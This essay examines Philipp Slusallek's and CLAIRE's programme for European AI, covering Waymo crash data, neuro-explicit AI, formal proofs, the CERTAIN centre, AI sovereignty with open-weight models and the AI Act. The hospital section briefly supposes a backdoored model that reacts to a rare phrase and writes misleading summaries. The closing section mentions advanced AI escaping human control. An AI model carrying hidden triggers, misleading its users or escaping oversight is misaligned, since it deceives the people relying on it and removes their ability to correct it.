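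An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also found a large benefit. Over about 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The IIHS gives higher crash rates than Waymo does for both Waymo vehicles and human drivers, so it probably counted a wider range of crashes. There is good evidence that Waymo vehicles crash less often than human drivers, though the size of the reduction depends on which crashes are counted.

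Waymo has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but this does not settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance, and Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion. The total also combines many versions of the software. Simulation has a clear advantage over the road record here, because a new version needs evidence before it has driven any miles.

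*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes billions of virtual miles and a new simulator that produces artificial camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light). Engineers can change the weather, move other road users or replay a recorded drive with the car acting differently. They can also simulate events that the fleet has almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

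Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of a driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results depend on Waymo's own reconstructions, so they are weaker evidence than its road record.

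Slusallek was right in 2018 that developers would need synthetic data for rare situations. He expected academic partners to contribute separate models of people, materials and traffic, but Waymo's simulator adapts Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. A single company has therefore built much of what he thought required a shared European platform. Separate models may still be better for certification, because an inspector can examine an explicit value for tyre grip more easily than a large neural network that has learned how cars tend to slow down.

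### Neuro-explicit AI

Slusallek also wants explicit knowledge inside the AI system. DFKI researchers call the result neuro-explicit AI. It combines neural networks, which learn from data, with rules, physical laws or logical reasoning that people can read. In CERTAIN's *Method*, the researchers expect that a system will not need to learn what its developers can state directly, and that this knowledge can steer the rest of its learning towards more robust results.

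The child and the car can serve as a small example. A parked van hides everything beyond 20 metres. A neural network looks at the camera images and estimates this distance. An explicit rule then limits the speed v so that the car can stop within it:

reaction time × v + v² / (2 × braking rate) ≤ 20 metres

With the figures used earlier, the limit is about 51 km/h on a dry road and 46 km/h on a wet one. An engineer can prove that a car following this rule stops in time if the distance, reaction time and braking rate are correct. The proof does not show that the network has estimated the distance correctly or detected the van, so the engineer still needs to test the network on real or synthetic images.

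In October 2024 DFKI and the consulting firm Accenture published a white paper on such systems. According to DFKI's *Responsible AI in the Automotive Industry* (2024), it covered two similar uses. One combined a learned driving policy with planning during the drive to avoid pedestrians. The other gave the vision system knowledge about how objects reflect light. The white paper also argued that deep learning had been less successful in autonomous driving than expected and was not trustworthy enough for reliable use there.

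Waymo's results make that judgement look dated. They show that a company can run a service that drives much more safely than the average human driver without first having a mathematical guarantee for the whole system. They don't refute the case for explicit knowledge, because they reflect the whole service, including remote human assistance and a formal process for approving each software release.

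### Generative models and mathematical proof

In February 2025 Slusallek and three DFKI colleagues, Antonio Krüger, Andreas Dengel and Kristian Kersting, made a broader argument for neuro-explicit AI in DFKI's *AI Action Summit*. They wrote that generative models "do not master deep symbolic generalisation", and that European research had shown fundamental limits to the American strategy of scaling them up. They did not define "deep symbolic generalisation", but they probably meant that such models cannot reliably apply abstract rules to problems unlike those they trained on.

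As a claim about ability, this is out of date. In 2026 AI systems proved major mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to settle. In October, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A long, correct argument that no human had found seems as clear a case of symbolic generalisation as any.

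In these successes, the generative model has to come up with the argument, though researchers often pair it with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. One could therefore call the successes themselves neuro-explicit, but the checker only accepts or rejects what it receives. OpenAI's model had found the proof a day before the Lean version existed.

The article's point about verification holds up much better. A model that is usually right can still make mistakes, and its fluent explanations do not show which answers are wrong. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model invents nonsense in a proof, because a formal checker rejects it and the model has to try again. People then need to trust only the small checking program and the statement it has checked.

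Anthropic has shown that this works on a large scale. According to its paper *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, in 13 million lines of Lean. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, and the achievement was to produce a proof that a computer can check.

A month later the company applied the approach to ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic researchers and the firm Theorem, describes machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines and concern the compiled code that a processor runs.

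The proofs rule out crashes and memory errors only for 239 test entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They do not show that a library does everything its users want.

This is good evidence for combining neural networks with formal methods, as the DFKI researchers recommend. It is weaker evidence for building explicit knowledge into the network, because Claude's checker is outside the model and examines its output. American companies are using the combination on this scale, so it is not the distinctively European alternative that the 2025 article described.

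It is also much easier to apply to software than to traffic. Engineers can describe precisely how a processor executes an instruction and what counts as a memory error, but they can't define as precisely which images contain a child. A proof checker could verify the speed rule in the van example, but testing the vision system would still require simulation and road data, with the uncertainty described above.

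### What CERTAIN has produced

DFKI launched CERTAIN, the Centre for European Research in Trusted AI, in Saarbrücken on 19 September 2023 to turn such methods into certification, with support from the EU's regional development fund. Slusallek sits on its advisory board, and DFKI's *2nd Trusted AI Day sends a strong signal for trustworthy artificial intelligence* also names him as its scientific director. On CERTAIN's team page, he says the research aims for formal and empirical guarantees (proofs and test results) of fairness, transparency and robustness as well as functionality.

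DFKI's *Trustworthy AI* divides the centre's approach into four kinds of guarantee:

- by design, where developers build in mechanisms for reliability from the start
- by tools, where they test a system under different conditions
- by insight, where visualisation and analysis help people understand how it works
- by interaction, where human feedback adapts it to what society expects

These methods are all useful but not equally strong. A proof about a speed limit is a guarantee in the ordinary sense. A visualisation may help an engineer find a fault, and feedback may improve a system's average behaviour, but neither rules out failures.

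DFKI's VeryHuman project, which studies how humanoid robots walk, comes closer to a guarantee. Its researchers combine simulation with control theory to build an abstract model of the robot's movement and prove properties of that model. The proofs cover only situations that the model represents, so DFKI overstates the result when it describes it as proof of safe and stable behaviour "in any situation".

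CERTAIN has so far been mainly a research network. Its overview of its work lists seven projects and doctoral research on topics such as safe reinforcement learning and the inner workings of language models. One project, MAC-MERLin, is close to Slusallek's programme because it aims to integrate expert knowledge and causal models into neural networks. Others deal with disinformation or with languages with little data. The overview lists no AI system that the centre has certified.

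The centre's purpose has also become less clear. At the launch, DFKI stressed the need for certificates or seals of quality, and CERTAIN's mission still includes helping to define "AI trust labels". But CERTAIN also says that it "does not create labels, but real orientation", and it offers training on the EU's AI Act. According to Slusallek, CERTAIN does basic research and connects researchers, while the Innovation and Quality Centre in Kaiserslautern gives companies practical quality testing and advice.

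That division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the inspections to others. The Kaiserslautern centre belongs to MISSION KI, an initiative of Germany's digital ministry that turns requirements such as transparency and non-discrimination into measurable test criteria. DFKI is building a test platform for it and plans to try the methods on five medical applications.

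## Dependence on foreign AI and the role of regulation

Certifying an AI system does not protect its buyer if a foreign supplier later withdraws it, raises the price or changes how it behaves. This is partly why Slusallek and CLAIRE want Europe to develop its own AI.

### Sovereignty and self-sufficiency

Technological sovereignty is Europe's ability to develop and run key technologies without depending on suppliers it does not control. In Germany it is more often called digital sovereignty. In *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa*, Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus (2026) treat it as a central condition for competitiveness and as an ability that the economy and society need as much as the state does.

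Self-sufficiency is a much more demanding goal than sovereignty. A self-sufficient Europe would make everything itself, from the chips to the finished application. *KI Souveränität für die Verwaltung* (Heinz and Blachetta, 2025), a presentation on AI in public administration, called this "full stack sovereignty" almost impossible. The United States has not achieved it either, since its AI companies rely on chips that a Taiwanese manufacturer makes with Dutch machines. Sovereignty requires only that a country can change suppliers, or build a replacement in time, if one of them fails it.

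Sovereignty requires more than putting foreign models on European computers. If an American company runs its model in a data centre in Frankfurt, the data may stay in Germany, but the company can still withdraw the model.

### A hospital with a Chinese model

Dependence is harder to judge with open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model. If a European hospital uses a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers to summarise patient records, the records stay in the building and the developer cannot switch off the hospital's copy. In daily use, the hospital is less dependent than one that sends its records to an American cloud service.

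The mathematician Gitta Kutyniok saw similar benefits for universities. In an interview with Dümler and Lüber (2025) in *AI made in Europe*, she agreed that being able to run the Chinese model DeepSeek locally was a major change, because local models cost less and users can adapt them better to European languages. She still wanted Europe to develop its own models.

One reason is that the hospital depends on the Chinese developer for the next version. Another is that it cannot fully inspect the model it has downloaded. The weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them whether the developer trained the model to behave differently in response to some rare phrase. If the hospital keeps the model off the internet, the model cannot send records abroad, but it could still write a misleading summary. In *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, Küsters grants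 that Chinese models are cheap, nearly as good as American ones and a form of insurance against losing access to those, but argues that Europe's choice of partner has fundamental consequences for its security.

The hospital can run the technology on its own, but it cannot develop it. If European engineers know how to retrain and improve the downloaded model, the hospital loses little when the Chinese releases stop. Otherwise, it will still have the same model two years later, with no way to update it. Europe's sovereignty in this case depends more on its skills and computers than on where the model came from.

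### CLAIRE's 2023 statement

CLAIRE set out its argument about dependence in *AI made in Europe: boost it or lose it*, a statement dated 26 June 2023. Hoos and Irgens prepared the text, and Slusallek was one of five contributors. He therefore probably supports its main argument, but he may not have chosen its wording.

The argument starts from the claim that AI, unlike electricity or the internet, "deeply incorporates societal values". This is broadly right about language models. Their developers decide which requests a model refuses and how it handles disputed subjects, and Chinese models tend to avoid topics that the Chinese government censors. But Europe does not necessarily have to train every model itself, because users can change some of this behaviour in an open-weight model. Europeans also disagree with each other about many of these values.

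CLAIRE's next premise is that a few companies outside Europe control the technology, mostly for short-term profit. The claim about control is even more clearly true in late 2026. Winter (2026), in *AI-Revolution*, cites a new report from AI100, a long-running international study of AI, which estimates that a leading model cost about 5 million dollars to develop in 2021, while a single training run now costs about 500 million. The computing facilities cost tens of billions more. Few organisations can afford this, and those building the most powerful systems are in the United States and China. Open models are only three to six months behind, but most of them come from the same two countries.

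CLAIRE concludes from this that technical dependence "quickly and necessarily" leads to economic and geopolitical dependence. "Necessarily" is too strong, because a buyer with several competing suppliers is better placed than a buyer with one, and dependence can be mutual, as it is between American chip designers and the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. But the risk is real. In June 2026, heise's *Europe can and must break free from AI dependencies* said a decision in Washington about Anthropic's model Fable 5 revealed Europe's structural dependence. It considered the immediate loss to cybersecurity organisations minor, since few of them had the prepared data needed to use the model well. A later decision might affect a model that hospitals or banks use every day.

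CLAIRE also argues that Europe's many modest investments have failed, a complaint Slusallek has made separately. It blames a mistaken belief that coordinating scattered projects would produce large effects. Yet it also asks for long-term funding for the existing research networks, grants for individual researchers and immediate investment in generative AI. CLAIRE therefore proposes one centre alongside the distributed system, with more money for both.

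The last premise of Slusallek's call is that regulation without innovation will not solve the problem. This is correct for dependence. The EU can require a foreign company to document its model or keep it off the market, but it cannot make the company offer its best model in Europe.

### The comparison with Celera

Like Slusallek in 2018, CLAIRE uses the Human Genome Project as a precedent, but it stresses the rivalry with Celera. In its account, people decided in the 1990s that knowledge of the genome was too important to leave to a single company and launched a massive public effort under American leadership. CLAIRE wants the same kind of public effort for AI.

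Competition from Celera made the public Human Genome Project speed up, but the project had begun in 1990, eight years before Celera was founded. The history therefore shows that an established public project can compete with a private newcomer, whereas a European AI centre would itself be the newcomer.

The genome project had a fixed target, and once its sequence was public, no company could take it back. An AI model becomes outdated within months, so a public centre would have to keep releasing competitive models to keep the technology public. The comparison with the genome project works better for research methods, data and tests, which stay useful for longer.

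### Merz and European computing power

The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, now uses language close to CLAIRE's. At a conference in Berlin on 2 November 2026, he called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI*). He wanted Germany to develop and operate its own technology along the whole supply chain, from hardware to software. Taken literally, that means self-sufficiency, but he also stated the more modest aim of not becoming "entirely dependent" on others, and he wants to work with countries such as France and Canada.

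Germany plans to quadruple its AI computing power by 2030, which means growth of about 41% a year from 2026. Its share of the world total will rise only if capacity elsewhere grows more slowly. At a summit in October, companies including Amazon and Nvidia joined pledges to invest more than 225 billion euros. Data centres owned by American companies would give Germany more capacity but not much more control. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP, 2025) had already warned that European models would need cloud services that are almost entirely in American hands. It cited the French developer Mistral, which partnered with Microsoft to reach a broad user base.

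Merz's speech shows that concern about dependence has reached the top of German politics, but not that a research centre is the best remedy. Stanciuc also cites the Ifo economics institute, which found that Germany is not ready to benefit fully from AI because of skills shortages, weak digital public services and paper-based processes. A German language model would be of little use to an office that still works on paper.

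### Should Europe simply buy the best models?

If foreign models are better, a European hospital or factory that uses them will do better work. Suppose switching to a weaker European model would cost a hospital group 1 million euros a year in lost quality and time, while suddenly losing the foreign model would cost it 10 million. The switch makes financial sense only if the chance of such a loss is above 10% a year, so most managers would keep the foreign model.

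A government, unlike a single hospital, has to consider what happens when every hospital loses the model at once. If a foreign state cuts off access, they will all look for a replacement in the same week, and the total damage would be greater than the sum of what each hospital had allowed for when choosing the model. This is a good argument for publicly funding a fallback, though hospitals would not need to use the European model every day.

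Open models make a fallback cheaper because European engineers can start from a published model. A German consortium has also built an open model, Soofi S, for applications in German. Ermisch (2026) reports in *AI made in Germany* that the model's training data, methods and weights are all public and that companies can run it on their own hardware. Access to the data and methods would remove much of the hospital's uncertainty about how the developer trained the model.

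A European model that lags too far behind may still go unused. Its developers would then learn little from users, and few companies would build products on it, so it would make a poor fallback. Europe could avoid this by specialising. *We are at the very forefront of research* (Lüber, 2025) reports that Kristian Kersting, one of the DFKI researchers who wrote with Slusallek in February 2025, sees Europe's strength in concrete business applications. Lucie Flek, a co-author of the AI100 report, disagrees with relying on smaller, specialised models alone. At the Bonn event described by Winter, she said that Europeans also need to work on large models, to understand how developers build them and apply that knowledge to specialised systems. Her argument is persuasive because it does not require the European model to be the best in the world. Engineers who have trained a large model themselves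 would be the ones able to keep the hospital's model up to date.

### What Slusallek has said himself

Slusallek himself has said little on record about dependence on foreign AI, and he does not appear to have made a major press statement devoted to it in German or English. The closest is his IPAI essay, probably from autumn 2024, in which he stressed catching up with the United States and China. In February 2025, he and three colleagues wrote in their DFKI article that the EU's planned gigafactories showed an awareness of "the need for technological independence".

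In July 2026 Saarland University (2026) announced that Slusallek's institute (DFKI) and Inria, the French national institute for digital research, want to set up a joint AI centre to make Europe more independent of the big technology companies. The centre is also meant to help the Saarland region. The plan involves only two countries, so it is much smaller than a CERN for AI but possibly easier to agree on.

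### CLAIRE and the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, for example those employers use to select job applicants. Most other systems face light duties or none. Developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have separate obligations.

CLAIRE liked this approach at first. In 2020 it largely endorsed the European Commission white paper setting out the plan and saw considerable potential in the paper's idea of a CERN-inspired "lighthouse centre", according to AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020). A DFKI press release on CLAIRE's reaction praised "a measured and well-reflected approach to the tricky issue of regulation".

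CLAIRE was much more critical of the draft law that followed in 2021. It supported the aim of protecting citizens while encouraging investment, but found that the draft missed its intended benefits and created "downsides of serious concern". Its feedback raised five major issues and 12 specific concerns, and made 14 recommendations. CLAIRE's public summary does not list them, but it shows that a main complaint was that the accompanying investment plan provided too little money for European leadership.

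Other researchers made more specific criticisms of the draft Act. It required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Markus Anderljung of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI told Science|Business that this was "just not how this works", because no dataset represents reality perfectly. Andrea Renda, a member of the Commission's expert group, worried that a supervisory board of government representatives would leave little room for scientists. The final Act partly addressed both objections. It requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible" and provides for a panel of independent scientific experts.

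In a survey CLAIRE published at the time, about three quarters of respondents agreed with regulating AI according to risk. They were split on whether the law would make AI transparent or protect people from abuses such as mass surveillance. The objections were therefore much more about how the EU would regulate AI than about whether it should.

By 2023 CLAIRE had softened its criticism. In a statement that June, it said the Act was likely to succeed, "at least to some measure", in protecting people and organisations from harmful uses of AI. It directed its anger at the failure of investment instead.

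The February 2025 DFKI article is more favourable to regulation. Slusallek and his co-authors argue that the public will broadly accept AI only if there are clear rules and trust mechanisms. They also hope that the AI Act's transparency requirements will favour the neuro-explicit systems they develop, and they want a European standard for trustworthy AI to become binding worldwide. But they warn that Europe's strategy "must not remain a mere regulatory project". The article offers no evidence that rules increase acceptance. The claim is plausible for medicine and transport, where people already rely on inspections, but less so for chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people adopted before the Act existed.

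### Is the Act a brake?

Critics, including Finger in a 2025 *Intereconomics* article, argue that the Act makes it harder for European companies to compete. In his comparison, the ten largest American AI companies had 19.2 times the market value of the ten largest European ones.

The Act cannot explain most of that gap. American technology companies were far ahead long before it entered into force in August 2024, and the main duties for high-risk systems still do not apply. The Act also covers American companies when they sell in Europe.

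Regulation can still hurt smaller companies more than large ones. If documentation and testing cost 300,000 euros, a firm with 10 million euros in revenue spends 3% of it on compliance, while Google would hardly notice. A law meant to make AI trustworthy could therefore increase dependence on large foreign suppliers. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), an interview study by Hacker, Kilian and Costas, lists uncertainty, tight deadlines and missing guidance among the obstacles. It also describes overlapping EU laws that make companies document the same thing more than once. Much of this burden comes from how the laws interact, and the EU could reduce it without giving up the protections.

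The EU has now postponed the heaviest duties, the rules for high-risk AI, through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in The National Law Review in July 2026, reported that the amendment had been in force since 27 July. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The later date would usually apply if the hospital's model became part of a diagnostic device.

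In its proposal, the European Commission said that technical standards were missing and that countries had been slow to name the authorities and inspection bodies. The German AI association KIBV (2026) called the proposed changes "meaningful steps". Consumer groups objected, and BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argued that simplification was turning into deregulation without clear evidence or an impact assessment.

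The reasons for the delay support one of Slusallek's main points. Inspectors cannot enforce requirements for accuracy or robustness until someone has decided how to measure these qualities, and he wants European researchers to do this kind of work. But CLAIRE's statements of 2021 and 2023 and the DFKI article all predate the amendment, so they do not show whether he or CAIRNE would accept a longer wait for better standards.

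### Extreme risks

The main concern of CLAIRE's 2023 statement is that Europe will fall behind. It mentions malicious uses and says that the weaknesses of generative AI are poorly understood, but it does not discuss some AI researchers' fear that advanced systems could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. Less than four weeks before the statement, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had signed a public warning that AI might cause human extinction.

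The February 2025 DFKI article does not discuss such risks either, and none of the titles in CLAIRE's list of its main statements mentions them. Slusallek may well have a view on these risks that does not appear in these texts.

The omission matters because CLAIRE wants state-of-the-art AI to be "available broadly and publicly". Publishing a model's weights reduces dependence, as in the hospital's case, but the developer cannot recall them if the model helps people build weapons. A public centre working at the frontier would need a rule for when to withhold a model. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the EU's code of practice for those developers includes loss of control among them. A European centre that released such models would probably have to address the question, though its advocates have not.
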